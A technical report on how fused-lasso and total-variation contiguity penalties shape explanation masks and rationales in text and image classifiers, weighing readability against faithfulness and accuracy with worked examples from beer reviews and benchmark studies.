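# Contiguity penalties for explanation masks: how the fused lasso makes rationales readable, and what it costs in faithfulness and accuracy

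## What a rationale is and how it is judged

A rationale is the part of an input that a system presents as the reason for a model's prediction, such as a set of words in a text or pixels in a photograph. It marks where in the input the evidence lay, but does not describe the computation behind the prediction. People can check this limited explanation quickly, which matters to a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis or a borrower who wants to contest a loan refusal.

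By default, methods that find rationales often pick scattered words. Many therefore add a contiguity penalty, which discourages keeping one word and dropping its neighbour, so that they select phrases instead. Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on what one wants from a rationale. People have wanted several different properties, and a rationale that has one does not reliably have the others.

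### A beer review and its masks

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) illustrate the idea in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* with a review from BeerAdvocate, a website where users describe and rate beers. The reviewer calls the beer delicious, praises its colour and smell, and gives it five stars for look and four for smell. In their view, a model that predicts the five stars for look should also point to the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The word "delicious" and the remarks on smell have no bearing on that rating.

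A mask records the choice as a list of numbers, one for each word, giving how much of the word to keep. A hard mask uses only 0 and 1. A soft mask allows anything between. Here are both for ten words from the middle of the review (the soft values are invented for illustration):

| Word | was | delicious | a | very | pleasant | ruby | red-amber | color | with | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
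| Hard mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft mask | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Thresholding the soft mask at 0.5 and top-k selection with k = 6, which keeps the six highest-scoring words, both recover the hard mask. In this example those six words form a span, meaning an unbroken run, but top-k selection does not require this.

Keeping 35% of a word sounds odd, but a neural network receives each word as a vector, and vectors can be mixed. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, compute each masked word as

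masked word = λ · (original word) + (1 − λ) · (uninformative filler)

where λ is the word's mask value and the filler is the padding symbol that the model has learned to ignore. With the values above, "delicious" would reach the model as 35% itself and 65% padding.

### Two settings

Lei and colleagues built a select-then-predict model with two networks. The first reads the whole review and picks a hard mask, and the second predicts the rating from the kept words alone. The two train together on the ratings, without human highlights. Words outside the rationale never reach the second network, so they cannot affect how it processes its input. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls such rationales faithful by construction, but acknowledges that this does not explain why the first network chose those words or how the second got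 from them to a label.

A post-hoc mask explains a model that is already trained and normally reads the full text. Brinner and Zarrieß take an ordinary classifier and, without changing it, use gradient descent to search for a mask for each text. The mask should hide as much of the text as possible while keeping the prediction strong and leaving little evidence for it in the hidden part. The search takes two to three minutes per text with BERT, a standard language model of the late 2010s. The mask is a hypothesis about a model that read the full text, so its faithfulness is not guaranteed by construction and has to be tested.

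A contiguity penalty can do different damage in each setting. In a select-then-predict model, it changes what the predictor learns from, which can lower accuracy. *UNIREX* (2021), a framework for training rationale extractors, notes that these models usually predict worse than ordinary ones anyway, partly because the predictor never sees the full input. A penalty on a post-hoc mask can make the explanation a worse description of the model, but it cannot affect the model's accuracy because the model is already fixed. Findings from one setting are therefore weak evidence about the other. The published numbers rarely allow a direct comparison, since researchers tend to report faithfulness only for soft or post-hoc scores and to assume that select-then-predict models are faithful.

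Some systems combine the two. Jain and colleagues score words with one model, convert the scores into a hard selection, and train a second model on only the selected words. The scores need not be faithful to the first model, because the rationale explains the second model.

### The texts

Much of the evidence comes from three text datasets. Two of them belong to *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each label.

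- BeerAdvocate holds about 1.5 million beer reviews with ratings from 0 to 5 stars for appearance, smell, palate, taste and overall impression, and about 1,000 of them carry labels showing which sentence discusses which aspect.
- Movies holds 2,000 film reviews, on average some 770 words long, that a model must classify as positive or negative, and its annotators marked phrases.
- MultiRC pairs passages of about 300 words with a question and a candidate answer, and the model must label the answer true or false on evidence that spreads over several sentences.

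Human highlights are an imperfect standard for judging rationales. In the Movies dataset, the original annotators marked 7.2% of the words on average, according to Brinner and Zarrieß; when DeYoung and colleagues had reviews annotated again to capture all the evidence, the share was 31.4%. A short rationale can therefore look complete against the first set of highlights and incomplete against the second. The BeerAdvocate labels cover whole sentences, so they can show that a selected word is in a sentence about the right aspect, but not that the selected words form a sensible phrase.

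### Accuracy, readability and plausibility

A contiguity penalty may change four things: predictive accuracy, readability, plausibility and faithfulness.

Predictive accuracy is how often the model predicts the correct label or, for beer ratings, how close its predicted score is to the reviewer's.

Readability is how easily people say they can read and understand the rationale. Jain and colleagues measured it by asking crowdworkers to rate extracted text from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy). They treat readability as one side of plausibility, but a rationale can be readable without being convincing. For example, a clear sentence about the brewery's car park is easy to read but doesn't support a judgment about the beer.

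Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to people. Researchers sometimes ask people directly, but more often they compute the rationale's overlap with human highlights, and the choice of overlap measure matters a good deal for contiguity. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures for hard masks. Token F1 combines the share of selected words that humans also marked with the share of human-marked words that the method found. IOU F1 is computed over spans, and a selected span counts as a hit if its overlap with a human span, divided by their union, exceeds 0.5.

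Suppose an annotator marks eleven words, from the phrase about the beer's colour through "with a relatively brilliant finish". The six-word rationale from the table lies wholly inside this span, and its token F1 is 0.71. Its overlap with the span is 6/11, or about 0.55, which counts as a hit, so its IOU F1 is 1. Now suppose the rationale instead selects every other word of the eleven, starting with the first. It still has six words, all marked by the annotator, and its token F1 is still 0.71. But each selected span is now one word long, with an overlap of 1/11, so IOU F1 drops to 0. A contiguity penalty can therefore raise a span-based score without selecting any more of the words the annotator marked.

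### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Faithfulness is how well a rationale reflects what the model actually used. No one can observe that directly, so the usual tests delete parts of the input and watch the prediction. Take the class that the model predicts from the full input x. Write p(x) for the probability it gives that class, p(r) for the probability of the same class when the model sees only the rationale r, and p(x without r) for the probability when the rationale is gone. DeYoung and colleagues then define

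sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

A better rationale scores lower on sufficiency, because the rationale alone should nearly reproduce the prediction, and higher on comprehensiveness, because removing what the model relied on should weaken the prediction.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that is 70% confident that a two-sentence film review is positive. Without the highlighted words, its confidence falls to 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. To complete the paper's example, suppose that the highlighted words alone give 65%. Sufficiency is then 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05, which is good. If they gave 80%, sufficiency would be −0.1, because the model would be more confident without the rest of the review.

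Sufficiency scores are easy to misread across papers because the sign varies. This report uses the original sign, where lower is better. Hsia and colleagues reverse it so that higher is better, as does *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020).

Both formulas assume a hard mask. For soft scores, DeYoung and colleagues either keep the top k words, where k is the average length of human rationales in the dataset, or average the result over several cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 50% of words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) handles soft scores without a cut-off. It multiplies each word's vector by its mask value to test sufficiency, and by one minus that value to test comprehensiveness.

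How far to trust these numbers is unsettled, partly because the two measures can contradict each other. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a small model with four input features and compare two rationales for the same prediction. Rescaled to probabilities, features 2 and 3 score 0.65 on sufficiency and 0.75 on comprehensiveness, while features 3 and 4 score 0.70 and 0.95. Lower sufficiency is better, so the first pair does better on that measure, but the second does better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. The researchers argue that the measures conflict because faithfulness is incompletely specified, so choosing a measure means choosing what a rationale is meant to show about the model.

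Deleting words from a review also produces text unlike anything in the training data, as *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) points out for sufficiency. A drop in confidence may therefore come from the strangeness of the input rather than the loss of evidence. A contiguous span looks more like ordinary text than the same number of scattered words, so the problem may affect the two to different degrees.

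Hsia and colleagues showed that these scores can be raised without changing the rationale. They wrapped a classifier in a second model that recognises inputs with words removed and then outputs whatever confidence improves the score. On the Movies dataset, comprehensiveness for one highlighting method rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while accuracy on normal reviews and, by design, the highlights stayed the same. Even randomly chosen words reached 0.65. Fitting a contiguity penalty does not manipulate the scores in this way, but a gain on them is still at best indirect evidence of a more faithful rationale.

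### Readable but unfaithful, faithful but unreadable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a film review that calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. Suppose the selector in a select-then-predict model has learned from its training data to treat "Iran" as a sign of a bad review, and from human highlights to pass on words that people find sensible. It therefore selects "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". A reader finds this rationale clear and reasonable, and "disappointed" is the only word the predictor received, but the rationale doesn't show that "Iran" determined the result.

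The opposite failure can occur without human highlights. The selecting part can predict the label and encode it in its selection, for example by selecting commas for one class and full stops for the other. The predictor then decodes the label from the punctuation. This rationale is faithful in the usual sense, because the predictor used exactly those marks, but it is useless to a reader.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested this by training a separate classifier to guess a model's decisions from the hard mask alone, meaning the pattern of zeros and ones without the words. For Lei and colleagues' model on IMDB film reviews, the classifier scored 69, where chance would give 50. They note that this does not prove that the predictor uses the pattern, only that nothing in the training prevents it.

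Plausibility and faithfulness also diverge in ordinary benchmark results. DeYoung and colleagues scored words in reviews from the Movies dataset using several methods, including attention weights (numbers inside the network that set how strongly it draws on each word) and LIME, which perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Attention weights agreed better with human highlights (0.42 against 0.28 on a measure of ranking quality), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.19 against 0.13). *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* found that even human highlights do not necessarily score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

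Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement. If people could tell by looking whether a rationale matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the rationale.

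## Why explanation masks come out in fragments

A mask can come out in fragments because of how the method searches for it, or because the model uses scattered words. The highlights look alike in both cases. A contiguity penalty can correct fragmentation caused by the search, but if the model does use scattered words, the penalty hides that from the reader.

### A charge for every word

The whole text would usually give the predictor all it needs, so methods that look for short rationales add a sparsity penalty. In its simplest form, the search minimises

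prediction loss + λ · (sum of the mask values)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts from the kept words, and λ is the charge per word. A word stays only if dropping it would raise the loss by more than λ.

Function words are rarely kept, because dropping one usually raises the loss by less than the penalty for keeping it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 0.02 per word and the phrase is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". If dropping "pleasant" would raise the loss by 0.20, "color" by 0.03 and each of the others by 0.01 or less, the mask keeps only "pleasant" and "color", with a gap between them. The penalty is the same for six adjacent words as for six words from different sentences, so it does not favour scattered words, but it also does not reward keeping the words that join a phrase.

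The result also depends on λ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes avoiding this for images by fixing the area of the mask in advance. Text methods often aim for a fixed share of the words, though Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, say that finding a reasonable share takes heavy tuning. A fixed budget does not remove fragmentation. The mask still selects content words first, and if the budget allows more words than the evidence needs, the prediction loss has little influence on which words fill the rest.

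### One telling word is often enough

Select-then-predict models usually train on what researchers call the maximum mutual information criterion. As *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) explains it, the aim is to find the part of the input that best predicts the output. Write Y for the label and Z for the rationale. Their mutual information is

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Y | Z) is what remains once the rationale is known. In practice, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the model gives the correct label probability p.

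Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, argue that this criterion has diminishing returns. Their example is a food review with two favourable clauses, "The food is very delicious" (R₁) and "I like it very much" (R₂). Either clause alone shows that the review is positive. Together they provide I(Y; R₁) + I(Y; R₂ | R₁) of information about the label Y, and the second term can be much smaller than I(Y; R₂), the information R₂ provides alone.

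The shape of the output function adds to the effect. A classifier typically adds up evidence into a score and squashes the score into a probability with a sigmoid, a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. Suppose that each clause adds 3 to the score:

| Kept text | Score | Probability of "positive" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| One clause | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Both clauses | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

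The first clause cuts the loss by 0.644 and the second by only about 0.046. With a penalty of 0.01 per word, the six words of the second clause would add 0.06, so the search leaves them out. The same arithmetic applies within a phrase. If "delicious" alone brings the score to 2.8, the loss is already down to 0.059, and adding "The food is very" would cut it by about 0.01 more but add 0.04 in penalty.

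Liu and colleagues tested whether adding more of the evidence brings diminishing returns in beer reviews. In passages that people had marked as evidence about aroma, they replaced some of the tokens with random ones from elsewhere in the same review, then gave the result to a trained predictor. Accuracy rose and the loss fell as the share of genuine tokens grew, but both changed more slowly once the share passed about 60%. A selector that has found most of the evidence therefore gets only a weak signal to find the rest. This is direct evidence for why rationales are incomplete, but only indirect evidence for why they are fragmented, because the experiment did not count spans.

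They then trained the selector instead on the size of the predictor's internal representation of the rationale, which kept growing as genuine tokens were added. Overlap with human highlights, measured by token F1, rose from 66.5 to 72.7 for appearance and from 65.8 to 68.7 for aroma. Both versions included a contiguity penalty, so at the strength they used, the penalty had not made up for the weak signal.

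Liu and colleagues acknowledge that returns do not always diminish, since two parts of a text can be more informative together than separately, as "not" and "good" are. Redundancy therefore explains why a mask drops the second of two compliments, but not why it would drop a negation.

Images have the same redundancy. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows a photograph of seals in which one small region, containing parts of a whiskered face, is enough to make a classifier over 90% confident of "seal". The smallest region whose removal prevents recognition is much larger because it has to cover every copy of the evidence, whereas a search for sufficient evidence can stop at one.

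### Separate decisions and noisy training

Many selectors decide on each word separately. The one that Liu and colleagues describe gives every token a probability of being kept, then draws each mask value independently. The network has read the whole text, so neighbouring probabilities tend to be related, but the result of one draw doesn't affect the next. If each word in a six-word phrase has a 90% probability of being kept, the selector keeps the whole phrase only 53% of the time. At 80%, it keeps the whole phrase 26% of the time.

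These random holes occur mainly in training. For the final mask, a selector usually takes the more likely option for each word, so the phrase would survive intact at either probability. But by then the predictor has been trained on broken phrases and has learned to do without some of their words, which weakens the selector's incentive to keep them. Small differences in probability can also split a phrase when its words are near the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, three adjacent words with probabilities of 0.55, 0.48 and 0.60 become two fragments.

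The alternative is to let the choices depend on each other. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) reports that HardKuma, a model with dependent choices, usually selects only one or two long spans in beer reviews. But HardKuma also had a strong contiguity constraint, so the observation does not show how much the dependence contributed.

Tokens can be smaller than words. BERT's tokeniser splits rare words into pieces and separates punctuation, so "red-amber" reaches the model as "red", a hyphen and "amber". The mask can then drop the hyphen and break up what a reader sees as one word, unless it gives the whole word a single value.

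Training a hard mask also adds noise. A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient to follow, so training has to estimate one from sampled masks. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) reports unsatisfactory image masks with fewer than four samples per step and attributes them to the high variance of the estimates. This noise can leave stray selections in parts of the input that don't affect the prediction.

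### Masks that exploit a fixed network

A post-hoc search can also fail more systematically. It adjusts thousands of mask values against a fixed network, and some of the possible masks change the prediction without covering anything important.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) encountered this problem with photographs in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They wanted to improve on explanations that use a single gradient, which often highlight areas with no obvious information. Their method searches for the smallest region to delete that makes the classifier's score for an object drop sharply. It deletes pixels by blurring them or replacing them with noise or a constant colour.

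The resulting mask for one photograph had structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and the mask for another left a pole intact but added sharp artefacts to the sky. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), which retells the case, identifies the pole as a maypole. The classifier no longer recognised either image, but the second mask did not show that the classifier had relied on the pole to recognise it.

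Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which contain small, specially patterned changes that people barely notice but that overturn a prediction. A mask with a free value at every pixel can produce such a pattern. Dabkowski and Gal show a nearly invisible mask that stops a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. They point out that masking always introduces evidence as well as removing it. For example, a region painted green may resemble grass and so raise the classifier's confidence in "giraffe". Chang and colleagues found more artefacts when they searched for a region to delete than when they searched for one to keep. They suspect that deletion is easier because it can succeed by raising the probability of any of the 999 other classes, whereas a kept region has to support one particular class.

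Both pairs of researchers added total variation, the image version of the contiguity penalty, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels of the mask. Fong and Vedaldi reasoned that a mask with a simple, regular structure could not adapt to the network's quirks. For the same reason, they optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it, and they randomly shifted the image by a few pixels during the search. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain a model by deleting parts of its input, describes these three measures as a way to prevent adversarial solutions. So the researchers first used total variation to guard against misleading masks, before the question arose of whether people find smooth masks easier to read.

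Total variation is only a partial safeguard against artefacts. Fong and Vedaldi list it at their usual weight among the settings for the mask with artefacts in the sky, which suggests that the penalty was not enough when they replaced the deleted region with a constant colour. They used blur by default because it creates fewer sharp contrasts. Dabkowski and Gal found that a mask optimised for a single image needs a large penalty, which makes it blurry and imprecise. They instead trained a separate network to produce masks, since a network that has to work on many images cannot easily fit artefacts to each one. Chang and colleagues filled the deleted region with realistic content from a generative model and got fewer artefacts. Total variation reduced them further, but too much of it erased real signal.

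Fong and Vedaldi accept that these artefacts explain part of the network's behaviour, though on images that it would almost never meet in normal use. Soft masks on text probably allow similar artefacts, because blending a word's vector with a filler's vector may produce one that matches no word the model has ever read.

### Evidence that really stands apart

Sometimes the fragments are correct. In the sentence "I would not, despite the handsome bottle, call this beer pleasant", a model that handles the negation has to combine "not" with "pleasant", which are separated by seven words. A mask with two pieces describes this accurately. A single span covering both words would also include "handsome", which is positive even though the sentence is negative about the beer.

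*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a task in which the model must name the relation between two marked nouns. In a sentence about avian flu viruses, of which "only four have caused human infections", the marked nouns are "viruses" and "infections", and the correct answer is that the first causes the second. The paper's version of Lei and colleagues' model selected one contiguous span, from "viruses" to "caused", and missed "infections". The paper's own model selected two separate pieces that included both nouns.

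Human highlights are also fragmented. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* notes that annotators of the Movies dataset tended to mark several short phrases, each highly predictive by itself. The paper therefore penalised rationales only when they had more than ten isolated spans or covered more than 20% of the review.

### A beer review in pieces

A review that Yu and colleagues use as their main illustration is harder to diagnose. The reviewer describes a beer as "really cloudy, lots of sediment, washed out yellow color", says that it looks "pretty gross", compares it to swamp water, and ends with "no head, no lacing" (lacing is the foam that clings to the glass). The label for appearance is negative. The three models they compared selected these pieces:

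| Model | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' model | "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no", "no" |
| The same design, but the selector also receives a predicted label | ". looks", "no", "no" |
| Yu and colleagues' full model | "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross", "no lacing" |

The first rationale was fragmented even though training penalised rationales with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. Several of the causes could explain this. The per-word penalty may have removed "head" and "lacing". Those words may also have been redundant, since "no" in a description of a beer's appearance is probably negative whatever follows.

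Yu and colleagues have a different explanation, degeneration, in which the selector encodes the label in its selection, as in the earlier example with commas and full stops. Most descriptions of appearance begin with a colour, so the selector can use some colour words to mark good reviews and others to mark bad ones. As evidence, they note that the model tended to select colour words in general, and that its accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a model that read the full text. They take the gap as a sign that the code did not generalise to new reviews.

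In a second example from the same model, a reviewer praises a dark beer for its "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", and the model selects "dark-brown/black color". This rationale is easy to read, but it is no better as an explanation than "yellow" was. A contiguity penalty would not improve it, because it is already one unbroken phrase.

To discourage such codes, Yu and colleagues added a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out, and trained the selector to make it fail. The full model selects a more sensible rationale, and its accuracy in this experiment was 80.4%. But the rationale is still in four pieces, and it still includes "lots" without "sediment". Degeneration and fragmentation are separate faults, so fixing one may not fix the other.

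The same paper also measured how much evidence each selector left out of its rationales, using a balanced version of the task on which the full text gave 87.1% accuracy. When the selector received a predicted label, the model reached 87.0% from the rationales alone. But a new predictor that saw only the unselected words reached 85.8%, so nearly all the evidence was also available outside the rationales. With the third network in training, accuracy was 85.3% from the rationales and 73.6% from the unselected words.

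### Telling an artefact from a fact

A mask's fragments reflect how the model works when the model does not need the words in the gaps. They are an artefact of the method when the mask has left out words the model relies on, or when they come from a quirk of the search.

The easiest way to check whether fragments reflect the model is to run the search again from a different random start. Fragments that move between runs probably don't. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (2019) reports different masks for the same image on repeated runs, even with a total variation penalty, while Chang and colleagues got similar masks from four random starts. Stability is only weak evidence, though, because a per-word penalty will remove the same function words every time.

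A more direct test of a post-hoc mask is to edit the words it omits and see whether the model's prediction changes. In the cloudy beer's review, one could change "no head, no lacing" to "no flaws, no complaints", keeping both occurrences of "no". If the prediction becomes more favourable, the model was using the nouns, and a mask that shows only "no" and "no" is misleading. If the prediction doesn't change over many such edits, the model probably does ignore the omitted words.

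Redundancy can spoil this test, because "pretty gross" may keep the prediction negative whatever happens to the nouns, so the other evidence has to be neutralised first. The replacements should also read like ordinary text, or the model may react to their strangeness. Scattered evidence calls for the opposite edit, which is to remove the distant "not", keep everything else, and see whether the prediction flips.

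Another check is whether the fragments remain when the classifier changes. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained networks to produce image masks, either against one fixed classifier or against a pool of versions of a classifier that kept learning from masked images. Using the pool generally led to more contiguous masks and, in some settings, seemed to reduce the need for a penalty. When the only aim was to hide evidence, the best total variation weights were 0.01 and 0.05 with the fixed classifier, but 0 and 0.001 with the pool. When the masks also had to preserve evidence, the best weight was 0.001 in both cases. Fragments that disappear with the pool probably came from quirks of one network. But, as Phang and colleagues stress, a mask trained this way shows what classifiers in general could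 use, and may be a poor explanation of any particular one.

Select-then-predict models need a different test, because their predictor never receives the words in the gaps and so cannot depend on them. One way to check whether training had to produce those fragments is to use data where the location of the evidence is known. Ruggeri and Signorelli generated 10,000 random strings of 20 characters, in which the class depends on whether the string contains "aba", "baa" or "abc". The true evidence is always one span of three characters. Four existing models classified the strings with F1 scores above 99, but the overlap between their selections and the true evidence was only 50 to 66.

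Ruggeri and Signorelli's own method trains a fresh predictor for every candidate selector, so that the two cannot reinforce each other's errors. This raised the overlap to 76, so much of the other models' error came from training. But it also failed to recover the full spans, selecting only 2.3 characters on average. It still classified the strings with an F1 of 99, although they were meant to require all three characters. Even with planted evidence, some of the missing characters may have been unnecessary to the predictor.

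## How the fused-lasso penalty joins words into spans

Unlike the sparsity penalty, the contiguity penalty depends on the positions of the kept words. Statisticians and image-processing researchers developed its form well before anyone applied it to rationales. Simple arithmetic explains most of its effect on a text.

### Regression and image denoising

The statistical ancestor is the lasso, a 1996 method for regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features. The lasso charges for the absolute size of each weight, and this pushes many weights to exactly zero. Tibshirani, Saunders and colleagues (2005), in *Sparsity and smoothness via the fused lasso*, extended the method to features that come in a meaningful order. Their fused lasso also charges for the difference between each weight and the next. As Shimamura, Ueki and colleagues (2016) write it in *Bayesian generalized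 fused lasso modeling via NEG distribution*, the penalty on weights β₁ to βₚ is

λ₁ · Σ |βⱼ| + λ₂ · Σ |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁|

where the second sum starts at the second weight. The first term makes weights zero and the second makes neighbouring weights equal, so the fitted weights form flat stretches. Setting λ₂ to 0 gives back the ordinary lasso.

The second term is also the one-dimensional form of total variation, which Rudin, Osher and Fatemi introduced to image processing in 1992, according to *An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis* (Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues, 2009). Rudin, Osher and Fatemi's method removes noise from a picture by looking for an image that stays close to the noisy one while keeping the total difference between neighbouring pixels small. Penalties on squared differences were already in use, but they blur the outlines of objects along with the noise, while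 total variation allows sharp edges.

### Counting boundaries

Lei and colleagues took over both terms for their beer-review model. With zₜ as the hard-mask value of word t, training minimises

prediction loss + λ₁ · Σ zₜ + λ₂ · Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first sum counts the kept words. On a hard mask, the second sum counts the boundaries between kept and dropped text, because each pair of neighbouring words adds 1 if the mask keeps one and drops the other, and 0 otherwise. The mask that keeps "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0, has two boundaries. Dropping "ruby" gives 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 0, which has four.

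A span in the middle of a text has two boundaries, so it adds 2λ₂ to the penalty whether it contains one word or fifty. *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (2020) defines the penalty for any network of neighbours, such as a chain of words or a grid of image locations. On a grid, the boundary count is the perimeter of the kept region. A square of 10 by 10 pixels has a perimeter of 40, while a strip of 1 by 100 pixels has the same area but a perimeter of 202. The penalty on images is therefore lower for compact shapes and higher for large regions, whereas the penalty on text depends only on the number of spans.

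### When a word survives and when a gap closes

Suppose that keeping a word lowers the prediction loss by a fixed amount, the word's value, and that the values of different words add up. An isolated word in the middle of a text then costs λ₁ for itself and 2λ₂ for its two boundaries, so it survives only if its value exceeds

λ₁ + 2λ₂

For a span of L words, the corresponding threshold is Lλ₁ + 2λ₂, which spreads the boundary penalty of 2λ₂ over all L words.

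For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice λ₁. An isolated word must therefore lower the loss by at least five times λ₁, or 0.001 to 0.002, to be worth selecting. These thresholds are small because the loss is small. The model predicts ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and is trained on squared error, so a prediction that is off by half a star has a loss of 0.01, and a network that reads the full text has an average squared error of about 0.009. A word that reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.45 stars lowers the loss by 0.0019, which is enough to select it on its own at the lowest setting but not at the highest.

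Now take two kept words with g useless words between them. Filling the gap adds gλ₁ to the sparsity charge, but it removes two boundaries and so saves 2λ₂. The best mask fills the gap if

gλ₁ < 2λ₂

With λ₂ = 2λ₁, this means g must be less than 4. Lei and colleagues' setting fills gaps of up to three useless words, and at four the penalty is the same whether or not the gap is filled. They chose the ratio "for simplicity", so the three-word limit does not come from any finding about how long gaps in phrases tend to be.

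The gap limit depends only on the ratio of the two penalty weights, while the survival threshold depends on their absolute size. Lei and colleagues also trained their model to retrieve similar questions from AskUbuntu, a help forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. That task has a different loss, and they tried λ₁ between 0.008 and 0.015, at least twenty times the beer settings. They set λ₂ to 0, λ₁ or 2λ₁. With λ₂ = 0, the penalty fills no gaps. With λ₂ = λ₁, it fills gaps of one word, and filling a gap of two leaves the total penalty unchanged. With λ₂ = 2λ₁, it again fills gaps of up to three words.

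A span can also grow outwards to absorb a valuable word that lies beyond g useless ones. This moves one boundary without adding any, so the extension improves the objective if the new word is worth more than (g + 1)λ₁. This threshold doesn't depend on λ₂. The contiguity penalty affects whether the mask breaks between two pieces of evidence, but not how far an existing span extends into the surrounding text.

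In real predictors, word values do not simply add up, since the value of "good" depends on whether the mask also keeps "not". The survival threshold still holds at an exact optimum if a word's value is defined as the rise in loss from dropping that word alone. If an isolated word's value were less than λ₁ + 2λ₂, dropping it would lower the penalized loss.

### A twelve-word example

In an example text of twelve words, word 4 has a value of 3, word 7 has a value of 2, word 11 has a value of 0.8, and the rest have a value of 0. The edges of the text carry no penalty, so a span that starts at word 1 or ends at word 12 has one fewer penalized boundary. The table gives each mask's score, which is the total value of the words it keeps minus both penalties. The best mask in each column is the one with the highest score.

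| Words kept | Value | Boundaries | λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 0 | λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 1 | λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 2 | λ₁ = 0.4, λ₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7 and 11 | 5.8 | 6 | **4.3** | −1.7 | −7.7 | −7.4 |
| 4 and 7 | 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| 4 alone | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| 4 to 7 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | **1.0** | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| 1 to 7 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 to 12 | 5.8 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
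| All twelve | 5.8 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | **1.0** |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |

Without a contiguity penalty, the best mask consists of three fragments, because each of the three words is worth more than 0.5.

At λ₂ = 1, which matches Lei and colleagues' ratio, the best mask is the span from word 4 to word 7. An isolated word must now contribute more than 2.5 to be kept. Word 7 contributes only 2, but the mask keeps it because extending the span from word 4 adds three words and a penalty of only 1.5. The mask drops word 11 because it contributes only 0.8, and extending the span to reach it would add four words and a penalty of 2. The gap rule would fill the three useless words before word 11 if the mask kept that word anyway. The penalty therefore produces a single span partly by adding words 5 and 6 and partly by discarding the evidence in word 11.

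At λ₂ = 2, the best mask is empty. Even the best span is no longer worth its two boundaries.

Lowering λ₁ from 0.5 to 0.4 at that strength changes the mask from empty to full. When the contiguity penalty doesn't apply at the start and end of the text, only the empty and full masks have no boundaries, so a strong enough penalty rules out all others. The full mask is chosen if the text's total value, here 5.8, exceeds the sparsity penalty for keeping every word, which is 6.0 at λ₁ = 0.5 and 4.8 at λ₁ = 0.4. Near the point where the two are equal, a small change in λ₁ can turn an empty rationale into one that highlights everything.

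Neither result is useful as an explanation, and researchers guard against them in several ways. Lei and colleagues chose values of λ₁ at which the extracted text was neither too long nor too short. Reviews in their data average 145 words, so keeping all of an average review adds a penalty of at least 0.029, about three times the typical error of a full-text model. *Single-Pass, Depth-Selective Reading for Multi-Aspect Sentiment Analysis* (2026) justifies its sparsity penalty as a way to stop the model from retaining every token. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026), which trains a network to highlight the text behind a classifier's decision, combines total variation with a penalty that applies only if the mask's area falls below a lower limit or rises above an upper one.

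### Text length and the edges of the text

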